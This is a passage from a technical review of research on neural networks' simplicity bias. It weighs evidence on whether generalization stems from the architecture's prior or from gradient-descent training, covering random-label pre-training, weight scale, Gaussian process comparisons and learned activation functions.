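The frequencies of a function of thousands of pixels are hard to control directly. Ramasinghe and colleagues therefore trained image classifiers first on randomly shuffled labels, which forces them to learn a very irregular function, and then on the correct labels. They compared nine architectures with and without this first stage. All models reached 100 percent training accuracy on the correct labels. The table gives test accuracy in percent for four of the architectures, first when training starts from random weights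 and then when it follows pre-training on random labels.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 86.7 → 80.9 | 57.8 → 46.6 | 48.9 → 28.2 |
| VGG16 | 88.2 → 71.6 | 56.9 → 36.3 | 41.0 → 21.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.2 → 62.7 | 54.4 → 30.6 | 43.3 → 28.1 |
| ConvMixer | 86.7 → 49.3 | 61.2 → 26.4 | 45.4 → 27.8 |

On the full ImageNet dataset, ConvMixer's accuracy fell from 74.2 to 45.7 percent. As a control, two models were pre-trained on labels swapped in a fixed way, apparently by renaming the classes consistently. Their test accuracy was about the same as when training started from random weights (85.3 percent for ConvMixer on CIFAR-10), so having to relearn the labels does not explain the drop in accuracy.

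These results show that a bad starting point can still affect a network after it fits its training data perfectly, even in architectures that normally generalize well. They do not test the effect of the prior, because the pre-trained weights come from an earlier round of training rather than a wider random distribution, and each architecture has the same prior in both conditions. Ramasinghe and colleagues also concede that pre-training on random labels may do other damage besides adding high frequencies.

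They used the same kind of comparison to test the popular idea that networks generalize when training ends in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. ReLU networks fit this idea, but in Gaussian networks the smooth solutions lay in sharper regions than the erratic ones.

### Networks with normalization and residual connections

Most current image classifiers have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and some form of normalization, which keeps the size of the signals steady. Xiao and colleagues calculated the kernels of very deep residual ReLU networks with and without layer normalization. Residual connections make the tangent kernel's entries grow exponentially, and normalization removes that growth. In both cases the condition number approaches $m/3 + 1$, close to its value for a plain ReLU network, so neither feature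 moves the kernel towards the identity. The calculation covers only the standard weight variance for ReLU.

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on such networks. They trained 6,250 copies of ResNet-9, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10, varying $\sigma_w$ from 0.1 to 2.5 along with the optimizer and the batch size. The networks used batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's input to a standard mean and variance over the current batch of images.

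The table shows test accuracy in percent with a batch size of 128. Adam is an optimizer that adjusts each weight's step size based on the recent size of its gradients.

| $\sigma_w$ | SGD, learning rate 0.001 | SGD, learning rate 0.01, weight penalty 0.01 | Adam, learning rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85.0 | 88.6 | 86.9 |
| 0.5 | 72.7 | 88.7 | 87.9 |
| 1.0 | 67.5 | 88.4 | 87.6 |
| 1.8 | 62.0 | 88.4 | 86.1 |
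| 2.5 | 58.6 | 88.4 | 84.5 |

With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a low learning rate, test accuracy fell by 26 points, although average training accuracy was at least 99.5 percent at every scale. When Das and colleagues ran the same method for 5,000 epochs (passes through the training set) instead of 300, the gap between the best and worst scales hardly changed. Adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights and raising the learning rate nearly eliminated the gap.

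Das and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of how much of the initial bias survives training. They conclude that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from regularization during training rather than from the prior. But they did not measure the prior, and it probably barely changed. Batch normalization cancels any change in the overall size of the weights feeding into it, so the untrained network computes nearly the same function at every $\sigma_w$. The last layer is an exception, because no normalization follows it and its biases do not grow with its weights. At small $\sigma_w$ this makes the untrained network's predictions closer to constant, but constant predictions help little when ten classes are equally common.

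$\sigma_w$ does change how far the network moves in training. Because normalization cancels the size of the weights, making them 25 times larger makes their gradients 25 times smaller. Each step of plain gradient descent is then 625 times smaller relative to the weights. Adam compensates for the smaller gradients, so its steps are only 25 times smaller relative to the weights. A weight penalty shrinks the weights, which makes the relative steps larger again. These differences in step size account for the order of the results without any change in the prior, and they suggest that the networks with large weights generalized poorly because they trained lazily.

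The results for different penalties are roughly what the weight-decay account of late generalization would predict. Das and colleagues calculate the total weight shrinkage by summing the learning rate over all steps and multiplying by the penalty strength. The gap was still 17.4 points when this total was about 0.9, but fell below 1 point when it was about 4.7.

Other changes had smaller effects. Replacing batch normalization with layer normalization, or adding random crops and flips of the images, reduced the gap under plain gradient descent but did not close it. ResNet-56 and ResNet-110 had gaps of 24.2 and 20.4 points, but at large $\sigma_w$ these deeper networks also fit the training images poorly, so poor generalization was not their only problem.

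The effect disappeared when Das and colleagues trained ResNet-9 with a standard recipe of momentum, weight decay, random crops and flips, and a learning rate of 0.1. Test accuracy was 94.2 percent for both $\sigma_w = 0.1$ and $\sigma_w = 2.5$. They did not test whether the same recipe would restore generalization in a network whose prior really is close to uniform, such as the sine networks of Mehta and colleagues.

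## Separating the effect of the prior from the effect of training

Large initial weights weaken the simplicity bias in tanh and sine networks but not in ReLU networks, yet they worsen generalization in all three. At least part of the decline must therefore come from training, but it is hard to say how much because raising the weight variance changes several things besides the prior.

In the ten-layer tanh networks of Mingard and colleagues, for example, raising $\sigma_w$ from 1 to 8 in every layer increases the typical size of the initial output from about 0.2 to about 7.6, according to the infinite-width theory without biases. Under cross-entropy loss, an output of 7.6 produces almost no gradient if its sign is correct and nearly the largest possible gradient if its sign is wrong. Training therefore starts by reversing the signs of about half of the outputs on the training set.

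The factor $\chi_1$ by which squared gradients grow from layer to layer also rises, from just under 1 to about 4.5, so squared gradients grow by a factor of several hundred thousand between the last hidden layer and the first. Larger gradients increase the relative change in the weights at each step, but the weights are also eight times larger, which reduces it. It therefore isn't obvious whether the chaotic network trains more lazily or less.

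### Subtracting the initial function

The effect of the initial outputs is the easiest to isolate. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, worked out what a very wide, lazily trained network keeps of the function it starts with. Let $h_0$ be the initial function, and let $\hat h[g]$ be the function the network would learn from examples of $g$ if its output started at zero. After training on a target $f$, the network computes

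$$h = \hat h[f] + \big(h_0 - \hat h[h_0]\big) .$$

The trained network's output is what it would have learned starting from zero, plus the part of its initial function $h_0$ that it could not have learned from the training inputs. If $h_0$ averages zero over random weights, the expected squared error is the error of a network that starts at zero plus the expected error of learning $h_0$, so a random initial output never reduces the expected error. The result holds for a broad class of regression losses but not for cross-entropy, which reaches its minimum only at infinite weights.

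To remove the extra term, Zhang and colleagues proposed antisymmetric initialization, which takes two copies of the network with identical initial weights and divides the difference of their outputs by $\sqrt 2$. This makes the initial output exactly zero and leaves the tangent kernel unchanged. An earlier trick duplicated only the neurons of the last hidden layer, which also makes the initial output zero but removes the contribution of all the earlier layers from the kernel. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) recommends the antisymmetric version as a simple way to control the bias from the initial output.

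Zhang and colleagues tested the antisymmetric trick on ReLU networks with enlarged weights. On ten points from a sine curve, the ordinary network's fit fluctuated wildly, while the antisymmetric network's fit was much flatter. On Boston house prices, with 400 training examples and a single hidden layer of 100,000 neurons, they report a "much smaller" test error with the trick, but show it only as a curve and give no figure. They also trained a narrower network on MNIST with cross-entropy, a setting the theorem doesn't cover, and the antisymmetric version passed 90 percent test accuracy after one pass through the data. They expect the advantage to be largest early in training, since the leftover initial function shrinks as training goes on.

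The initial output can account for much of the harm that large weights do to ReLU networks. Nobody seems to have tried antisymmetric initialization on a chaotic tanh or erf network. In the closest experiment, Ramasinghe and colleagues first trained a network with bell-shaped activations to output a constant. The network's later fit was still erratic, which suggests that the initial function was not the main problem there, although the first round of training also changed the weights.

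If a chaotic network's tangent kernel were exactly flat, removing the random initial output would leave an output of zero on every new input, so the network would make no prediction. At finite depth, the learned outputs on new inputs are small but not zero. For the 32-layer erf network with weight variance 4 and no biases, the kernel recursion on seven-bit inputs gives learned outputs less than a millionth the size of the labels. Normally the random initial output hides them. But a Boolean prediction depends only on the sign of the output, so once the initial output is removed, these small learned outputs determine every prediction.

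With 64 labels from a target that copies one input bit, those signs would be right on almost every new input, whereas the expected error without the trick is about 25 percent. On the parity of three bits, the error would instead rise to about a third. The network would be strongly biased toward low-degree functions, even though each of its two copies still draws its function from a nearly uniform prior.

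This calculation assumes infinite width, and in a real network, rounding errors and random variation in the kernel would probably hide a signal that small. But it still shows that antisymmetric initialization is not a neutral control. When only the last layer trains, a randomly initialized network ends at a random sample from the Gaussian process posterior, while an antisymmetric one ends at the posterior mean. The two can classify very differently, so good generalization from an antisymmetric chaotic network would not refute the prior-based account.

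### Replacing gradient descent with Gaussian process inference

A more drastic control computes the posterior directly, without gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues did this in 2020 for fully connected, convolutional and LSTM networks, using two-class versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), film reviews, and a small dataset of radar signals. For each task they also trained between $10^4$ and $10^6$ networks from fresh random weights, stopped each one after the first pass that classified every training example correctly, and recorded its labels on a fixed test set. They counted each distinct set of test labels as one function.

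They then compared how often training found a function with its posterior probability under the corresponding Gaussian process. The posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. The functions that training found most often were among the few with high posterior probability, and even among these, frequency and posterior probability correlated well. The agreement held for stochastic gradient descent and four of its variants. Adding max-pooling to a convolutional network, which keeps only the largest value in each neighborhood of the image, raised the probability of the best function they found, both under training and under the Gaussian process.

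They could sample from the posterior exactly with squared error, but had to approximate it with cross-entropy. They applied the approximation to functions with errors from 0 to 100 percent, which they made by choosing the test labels, but compared the results with training only for functions that training had found. That comparison cannot reveal functions that have high posterior probability but that training does not find.

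The squared-error posterior has a different drawback as a control, because it depends on the size of the outputs as well as on the prior over Boolean functions. Multiplying all the outputs of a random network by 10 doesn't change the prior probability of any Boolean function. The posterior mean given labels of $\pm 1$ also stays the same, but the random part of each posterior sample becomes ten times larger, so more of the samples get new inputs wrong. A ReLU network with large weights should therefore generalize worse under exact Bayesian inference with squared error, even without gradient descent. This may partly explain why the ReLU networks in the Boolean experiments did worse at large $\sigma_w$ under squared error. A posterior that requires only the correct bits does not depend on output size, so it is better for testing the prior-based account.

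It is unclear whether anyone has made this comparison in the chaotic regime. The networks in the 2020 study started from typical settings. The Gaussian process comparison in the later Boolean study may not have been in the chaotic regime either, since Mingard and colleagues give no value of $\sigma_w$ for it. Their successful prediction at $\sigma_w = 8$ came from the rough formula for complexity, not from Gaussian process inference. They also say that their results do not rule out useful biases from gradient descent.

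### Drawing weights until a network fits

Gaussian process inference describes infinitely wide networks. For a finite network, one can sample the posterior by guess and check, which means drawing random weights repeatedly and keeping only the networks that get every training label right. This method uses no gradients, and there is no initial function to subtract. The computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of labels, so experimenters have used the method only with very small training sets.

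Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared guess and check with stochastic gradient descent and concluded that the architecture, not the optimizer, is mainly responsible for generalization. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced much of the apparent agreement between the two methods to the size of the initial weights. They collected 2,000 small convolutional ReLU networks by each method, all correctly classifying 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. When they drew every weight uniformly between $-1$ and $1$, as Chiang and colleagues had, average test accuracy was 83.6 percent for trained networks and 82.8 percent for guess-and-check networks. With weights of the standard size, accuracy rose to 96.3 percent for trained networks and stayed about the same for guess-and-check networks.

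Rescaling the weights of these networks does not change which classifier they compute, so the prior was the same throughout. With smaller initial weights, the error of the trained networks still fell from 16.4 to 3.7 percent, so the difference came from training rather than the prior. Peleg and Hein explain that large weights produce large outputs, which make the loss already tiny when the network first gets every label right. The gradients then nearly vanish, and training stalls with the decision boundary close to the training images. From smaller weights, training continues and moves the boundary further away.

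In another experiment, gradient descent started from random networks that already fit the data. Test accuracy improved in almost every case, and the results looked like those of ordinary training. Functions that generalize as well as the trained ones must therefore occupy only a small part of the volume of parameter space that fits the data.

This seems to contradict the close agreement Mingard and colleagues found, but the two studies stopped training at different points. Peleg and Hein trained for 60 passes through the data, far longer than most networks need to fit 16 images. After a single pass, the trained networks had margins similar to the random ones. Even then they were more accurate than random networks with the same margin, so stopping time probably explains only part of the difference. The tiny training sets may also matter.

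The two methods also responded differently to changes in the architecture. The table summarizes results for the convolutional networks.

| Change | Random networks that fit | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instead of large initial weights | No change | Much better |
| More width | Almost no change | Better |
| More depth, digits 0 and 7 | Worse | About the same |
| More depth, harder pairs of classes | Worse | Worse |

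Width did not change the chance that a random network fits the data either. This is expected if the prior was already close to its infinite-width limit, and it means that the benefit of width in these experiments came from gradient descent. Adding depth lowered the chance of a fit. Peleg and Hein take this as a sign that deeper networks produce more complex functions, but another possible reason is that deep random ReLU networks tend toward constant functions, which cannot fit a training set with two classes. The harm from depth may therefore come from too strong a preference for constant functions, in which case these results don't show what happens when a simplicity bias disappears.

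*Deep lifts* provides some theory for guess and check. Its main theorem concerns ReLU networks of width $W$ and depth $D$ with weights drawn uniformly from $[-M, M]$, conditioned on fitting $n$ examples. If a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can explain the data, the error of the random network is, with high probability, at most of order

$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n} ,$$

up to logarithmic factors. The proof shows that one can embed the small network in the large one in so many ways that these copies outweigh the networks that fit the data and generalize badly. $M$ enters only through a logarithm, so a wider range of weights hardly affects the guarantee. That agrees with what Peleg and Hein observed. Their random networks did not get worse with width, as the bound would allow, and for 16 images the bound is too loose to guarantee anything.

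All of these results are for ReLU networks, and I know of no published guess-and-check experiment in the chaotic regime.

 

Mingard and colleagues found no simple functions in $10^4$ training runs of chaotic networks on five-bit inputs. But an unbiased learner given the same 16 labels would probably have found none either, because it would pick any particular function that fits them once in 65,536 runs on average. The result does not show whether gradient descent did better or worse than random sampling from the same prior.

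### Kernels of narrow chaotic networks

Much of the argument that chaotic networks memorize relies on infinite-width kernels, but some of the experiments used very narrow networks. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* notes that at finite width, the tangent kernel changes during training and may even be random. In *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022) calculated how random it is for ReLU networks whose depth is comparable to their width.

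They let depth and width grow together with a fixed ratio $\lambda$ of depth to width. For weight variance above 2, which they call the chaotic phase, the diagonal entries of the kernel satisfy

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Theta(x,x)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\Theta(x,x)]^2} \;\to\; \frac{e^{5\lambda}}{2\lambda}\left(1 - \frac{1-e^{-4\lambda}}{4\lambda}\right) .$$

A ratio of 1 means the kernel does not vary between draws. The table applies the formula to some depths and widths.

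| Layers | Width | Ratio | Standard deviation relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.04 | 19% |
| 32 | 1,000 | 1.12 | 35% |
| 10 | 40 | 2.6 | 125% |
| 32 | 40 | 24 | 480% |

The main network in the Boolean experiments has ten layers of 40 neurons. At that size, the kernel of a ReLU network varies so much between draws that its average is a poor guide to the kernel of any one network. At the boundary between the phases, the variation also grows exponentially with $\lambda$, though more slowly, and in the ordered phase it disappears in the limit.

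The kernel also changes during training. Seleznova and Kutyniok proved that in the chaotic phase, the expected relative change in a diagonal entry of the kernel after one step of gradient descent on a single example grows without limit, while in the ordered phase it goes to zero. However, they held the learning rate fixed, and the change per step would be smaller at the lower learning rates that deep chaotic networks need. Scaling up the output can also keep training lazy in the chaotic phase, but only if the scaling factor grows exponentially with depth. Even then, the initial kernel is still random.

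In an experiment with 20-layer networks of width 300 on MNIST, the tangent kernel developed larger values between images of the same digit than between images of different digits. Test performance seemed better when this gap was larger. A kernel that starts with no information about the labels can therefore acquire some during training.

These results do not transfer directly to chaotic tanh networks. For ReLU networks, "chaotic" here means only that gradients explode. At any depth, the average kernel between different inputs is at least a quarter of its value on the diagonal, so the kernel never becomes flat and the simplicity bias never disappears. Gradients also explode in chaotic tanh networks, so similar random variation is likely, but the formula does not apply to them.

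Random variation in the kernel probably would not by itself help a chaotic network generalize. In a network 1,000 neurons wide, random off-diagonal entries might be a few percent of the diagonal, far larger than the faint signal that survives 32 erf layers at infinite width. But they have no systematic relation to the target, so they would mostly add noise. The change in the kernel during training matters more, because it depends on the labels. Xiao and colleagues' convolutional networks had finite width and still performed at chance deep in the chaotic regime, so any such change was not enough, at least in that experiment.

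### A decisive comparison

The missing experiment would compare gradient descent with guess and check on the same chaotic network, target and training labels. With five-bit inputs, this would take fairly little compute. If the prior is nearly uniform, a random network fits 16 labels about once in 65,536 draws, so $10^8$ draws give about 1,500 networks that fit. That is enough to estimate their average error on the other 16 inputs to within about a third of a percentage point. Mingard and colleagues have already drawn $10^8$ five-bit networks at $\sigma_w = 8$, so for the ten-layer tanh network, the guess-and-check half of the comparison may need only a new analysis of existing samples.

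The target function should output ones and zeros equally often, like a function that copies one input bit. Training should use no weight decay and stop when the network first fits the labels.

The experimenter also needs to vary training without changing the prior. In a network without an output bias, multiplying the last layer's weights by a positive constant changes the size of every output but not its sign, so every Boolean function keeps its prior probability. The rescaling does change the initial outputs, the gradients and how lazily the network trains. Using a separate learning rate for each layer would compensate for exploding gradients, also without changing the prior. Testing these changes at different hidden-layer weight variances would show how much of the decline each factor causes.

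For a nearly uniform prior, a sine network with one hidden layer is a better choice than a deep tanh or erf network, because it has no long chain of layers in which gradients can explode, and its kernel varies little between draws if the layer is wide. Suppose the inputs are five bits written as $\pm 1$, with an extra input fixed at 1 so that the network isn't restricted to odd functions, and the first layer has a weight variance of 16 and no biases. At infinite width, the outputs on any two different inputs then have a correlation of at most 0.005 in absolute value, and no Boolean function is more than about 1.2 times as likely as the average one.

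Guess and check on this network should get close to 50 percent of the unseen inputs wrong. If gradient descent has about the same error at every output scale and learning rate that fits the data, then training adds no useful bias on this problem, and the prior-based account passes its hardest test. If gradient descent does much better at some scale, it must have a bias that does not come from the prior. The image experiments of Mehta and colleagues suggest the first outcome, since their sine networks kept memorizing over a wide range of first-layer learning rates. But those experiments kept the second layer at its usual scale, and shrinking it is the most obvious way to make such a network learn features.

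A third possibility is that trained ten-layer tanh networks at $\sigma_w = 8$ do clearly worse than random networks that fit the same labels. Exploding gradients or large initial outputs would then have caused part of the decline that Mingard and colleagues attribute to the prior.

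## Targets on which a weaker simplicity bias does better

Damien Teney and his collaborators have found that networks with a weaker simplicity bias generalize better than ReLU networks on several kinds of task, including arithmetic and some tabular data. But in the chaotic Boolean networks, weakening the bias hurt generalization on simple targets and brought no comparable gain on complex ones. The results probably differ because a network does well on a complex target only if its prior favors that kind of target, and losing a preference for simple functions does not create such a prior.

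### The complexity of random networks

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney's group drew networks with random weights and two inputs, and evaluated each one on a 64-by-64 grid of points. This turns the network's function into a small grayscale image. From the image's Fourier transform $\tilde f$ they calculated an average frequency,

$$C(f) = \frac{\sum_k |\tilde f(k)|\,\|k\|}{\sum_k |\tilde f(k)|} ,$$

which is low if the output varies slowly across the grid. Two other measures, one using polynomials and one using Lempel-Ziv compression, gave closely correlated results.

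Random ReLU networks had low complexity at every depth and weight size. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations, complexity rose steeply with both, consistent with the kernel calculations. Width made no difference. Layer normalization removed the effect of weight size for every activation function, and residual connections kept complexity near its lowest level at any depth. Multiplying hidden signals together, as attention layers do, raised complexity even in ReLU networks.

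These numbers describe a typical random function, but they don't give the probability of any particular function.

### Sums with a remainder

To test whether these differences carry over to trained networks, the group used a task in which each input is a list of integers from 0 to 15. The label depends on whether the remainder of their sum divided by $M$ falls in the lower or upper part of its range. A smaller $M$ makes the label change more often as the sum grows. Four-layer ReLU networks generalized for $M = 10$ but not for $M = 7$ or $M = 4$, although they could fit the training data perfectly.

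For the other activation functions, the group varied the simplicity bias by multiplying the input to every neuron by a constant $\alpha$, so that each layer computes $\phi(\alpha(Wx+b))$. A random network then computes the same function as one whose weights and biases are all $\alpha$ times larger, but its weights stay at their usual size. Because the group trained with Adam, each step should also stay about the same size relative to the weights. This avoids one side effect of large weights, though $\alpha$ still changes the tangent kernel.

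With a suitable $\alpha$, some of these networks learned all three versions of the task. For networks with bell-shaped activations, accuracy peaked at an intermediate $\alpha$, and the peak moved to larger values as $M$ fell. So the more irregular targets needed a weaker simplicity bias, but weakening it too far reduced accuracy. Networks with some activation functions failed at every $\alpha$, so the right overall level of complexity is not enough to learn the task.

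A second experiment used images of handwritten digits beside a band of color, and both the digit and the color predicted the label during training. At small $\alpha$ the networks relied on the color, which is the simpler cue. They used the digit most at an intermediate $\alpha$, and accuracy on the digit fell at larger values, especially for sine networks.

The group also questioned the view of Ramasinghe and colleagues that a complex starting function causes a complex result. They pre-trained small networks on rapid waves, then trained them on slower ones, and report that traces of the rapid waves eventually disappeared. Tanh networks kept the traces longer than ReLU networks, even after the group shuffled the weights within each layer, which destroys the learned function but preserves the sizes of the weights. This suggests that weight size has an effect beyond the function a network starts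 from. The results are preliminary and don't establish that the image classifiers pre-trained on random labels would recover the same way.

### A complex prior and a uniform prior

A prior that favors complex functions can be just as uneven as one that favors simple functions. To construct one, write outputs as $\pm 1$, take the prior $P$ of a ReLU network, and choose a fixed function $g$ with no pattern. Define

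$$Q(f) = P(f \cdot g) ,$$

where $f \cdot g$ multiplies the two outputs at every input. If $P$ gives one of the constant functions a probability of 10 percent, $Q$ gives the same probability to $g$ or its negative. Learning a target $t$ with $Q$ is the same as multiplying all the labels by $g$, learning $t \cdot g$ with $P$, and multiplying the predictions by $g$ again. So $Q$ learns $g$ as easily as a ReLU network learns a constant.

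Nearly every function drawn from either $Q$ or a uniform prior would look like noise, so average complexity doesn't distinguish them. But on the target $g$, a learner using $Q$ would soon make almost no errors, while one using the uniform prior would still be guessing on every unseen input.

Neither learner beats chance when averaged over all targets. When $t$ runs over every Boolean function, $t \cdot g$ does too, so $Q$ and $P$ have the same average error, 50 percent on unseen inputs. Both do better on the targets they favor and worse on others, whereas the uniform prior gives 50 percent error on every target. The conservation law of Simon and colleagues imposes the same kind of trade-off on kernels, and they conclude that one has to choose a kernel to suit the task.

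*Neural Redshift* includes a model with a uniform prior over frequencies. The model has one sine neuron per frequency, and training can adjust only the phases and output weights. Trained on 40 percent of a photograph's pixels, it fitted them perfectly, but its predictions for the other pixels looked essentially random. Chiang and colleagues found that random networks which fit the data tend to generalize, but *Neural Redshift* reports that the finding does not hold for this model. Because its frequencies are fixed, the model cannot learn features, so both the prior-based and training-based accounts predict its failure.

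Increasing the weight variance can flatten the prior of a fully connected network on Boolean inputs, but it cannot produce a prior like $Q$ for every $g$. If $g$ is the parity of all the bits, multiplying by $g$ turns a parity of degree $k$ into one of degree $n-k$, so $Q$ would need eigenvalues that rise with degree, which Yang and Salman's theorem rules out.

*Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2021) reports a large improvement on full parity from a sine-like activation function. This activation gives the network a sharply peaked, odd kernel, which in lazy training cannot favor full parity over the other odd parities. The improvement therefore seems to come from the symmetry between opposite inputs, if the number of bits is odd, and from removing the bias toward giving similar inputs similar labels.

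### Activation functions learned for each task

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues searched for activation functions that suit particular datasets. They described each function by about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network from fresh random weights with the function held fixed, and an outer loop moved the points to reduce the network's error on held-out data. They then froze the function and trained new networks with it from scratch.

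On four standard image classification datasets, the learned activation functions barely improved on ReLU. Searches that started from ReLU ended close to GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use. Starting from zero instead produced short bursts of oscillation that look nothing like ReLU but worked about as well.

The results changed when the networks had to output the class number as a single quantity. This target is more irregular because classes with neighboring numbers don't necessarily look alike. The table gives test accuracy in percent for networks with four hidden layers, after rounding each output to the nearest class.

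| Activation function | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 76.7 | 73.9 | 42.9 | 16.1 |
| Learned on the same dataset | 79.7 | 75.1 | 54.1 | 22.6 |
| Learned on all four | 76.2 | 72.8 | 45.0 | 17.4 |

More complex trained networks tended to be more accurate here, but there was no clear relation in classification. The learned activation functions did not transfer well. When Teney and colleagues used a function on a dataset other than the one it was learned on, it did worse than ReLU in eight of twelve cases. The function learned on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy on MNIST from 76.7 to 57.6 percent. If any reduction in simplicity bias were enough for these targets, one would expect the functions to transfer better.

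On 16 tabular datasets, ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. Learning a separate activation function for each input column worked best, because it let the network change its output sharply at particular values of one column, as a decision tree does. The best level of complexity varied by dataset. On some it was low, and ReLU did quite well.

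The largest gains came on 22 arithmetic and algebraic tasks that researchers use to study grokking. Without weight decay, ReLU networks with one hidden layer averaged 19.9 percent accuracy. A single activation function learned on all 22 tasks raised the average to 61.5 percent, and functions learned on individual tasks averaged 54.0 percent across the whole set. For modular addition, the learned functions resembled sine waves, and training converged about ten times faster, with almost no delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. This supports the view of Kumar and colleagues that the delay comes partly from a mismatch between the initial network and the target.

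The comparison with ReLU gives the learned activation functions some advantage, since the outer loop had already used examples of the target to shape them. But the team tuned the learning rate and other settings for ReLU and reused them for the learned functions, which should have favored ReLU.

### Why sine suits modular addition

Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, explain why a sine-like function helps with this task. If each number $s$ is represented by the angle $2\pi s/p$, adding the angles is equivalent to adding the numbers modulo $p$, because a full turn returns to the start. Two sine neurons, one shifted by a quarter turn, encode the total angle, and the output layer picks the remainder whose angle is closest. Two neurons are enough for any number of terms, whereas a ReLU network with one hidden layer needs a width that grows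 with the number of terms. In experiments with matched architectures, the sine networks generalized consistently better than the ReLU networks.

Modular addition, like full parity, has a very short description but is complex when measured by frequency. Whether a network that favors it has a weak simplicity bias therefore depends on the measure of complexity.

However, sine neurons do not guarantee generalization. Huang and Li cite a classical result that the sign of $\sin(ax)$, with only $a$ adjustable, can match any labels on arbitrarily large sets of whole numbers. Their own guarantee for narrow networks applies only to bounded inputs and works by limiting how many different functions the network can compute. It doesn't show that random weights are likely to give modular addition, which requires quite particular angles.

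### Later results on larger models

In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar search to transformers. On algorithmic tasks, the gains were large but specific to the task. An architecture optimized for memorizing arbitrary pairs improved accuracy on that task by 43 points after a fixed number of steps, but reduced accuracy on copying a sequence by 15 points. On a dataset of children's stories, the best learned function raised the share of correctly predicted tokens only from 63.7 to 64.4 percent. Architectures optimized for one of seven language and code datasets mostly worked about as well on the other six, but one optimized for nested arithmetic raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by at least 13 percent on all seven.

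A search at Google DeepMind had similar results. In *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues (2026) used language models to propose activation functions and scored them on synthetic data outside the training range. Several of the best added a small wave to a GELU-like curve, for example $\mathrm{GELU}(x) + 0.1\sin x$. Its test loss on the synthetic tasks was about 40 percent lower than ReLU's. It also did slightly better than ReLU on ImageNet and about equally well on CIFAR-10. The function with the lowest loss on the synthetic tasks did much worse than ReLU on images, so the search had overfitted.

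Even within image classification, the best strength of the simplicity bias depends on the test. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) made CLIP models, which match images with text, smoother or less smooth and then fine-tuned them. The smoother models did better on images from a different distribution, while the less smooth, more complex ones better resisted images altered to fool them.

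Chang and colleagues also criticize complexity measures based on how much the output changes, because a simple function with large outputs can score as high as a complex one. The 2025 study of learned activation functions used such a measure. The problem affects the study's regression results less, because the targets fix the scale of the outputs.

Most of these gains come from small networks. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* notes that in ordinary training, differences between activation functions often shrink once people tune the model's size and optimization.

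### Which explanation the results challenge

The results show that a stronger simplicity bias is not always better. They are still consistent with the claim that the bias explains why ReLU networks generalize on simple targets, because that claim also implies that these networks should struggle on complex ones. The image classification results support the claim less than one might expect. Networks of different complexity reached similar accuracy on those tasks, so a moderate bias may be enough.

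The results fit well with the broader claim that the prior explains generalization, because that claim requires the target to have a high enough prior probability but doesn't require it to be simple. However, none of these experiments estimated that probability. Changing the activation function also changes the tangent kernel and the speed of training, and the outer loop selected activation functions by how well networks performed after gradient descent. The outer loop could therefore have improved the training as much as the prior.

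Teney and colleagues examined the functions near their trained networks in weight space. On tabular data, randomly changing the best network's weights usually gave even more complex functions, while the functions near less accurate networks were simpler. They conclude that the simplicity bias comes from the architecture and is not an inevitable effect of gradient descent. The evidence shows that gradient descent doesn't force every architecture toward simple functions, but gradient descent may still add a bias of its own.

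One of their experiments suggests this. They trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, where either half was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Networks with a learned activation function relied more on the photograph, but with enough further training they came to rely mainly on the digit again.
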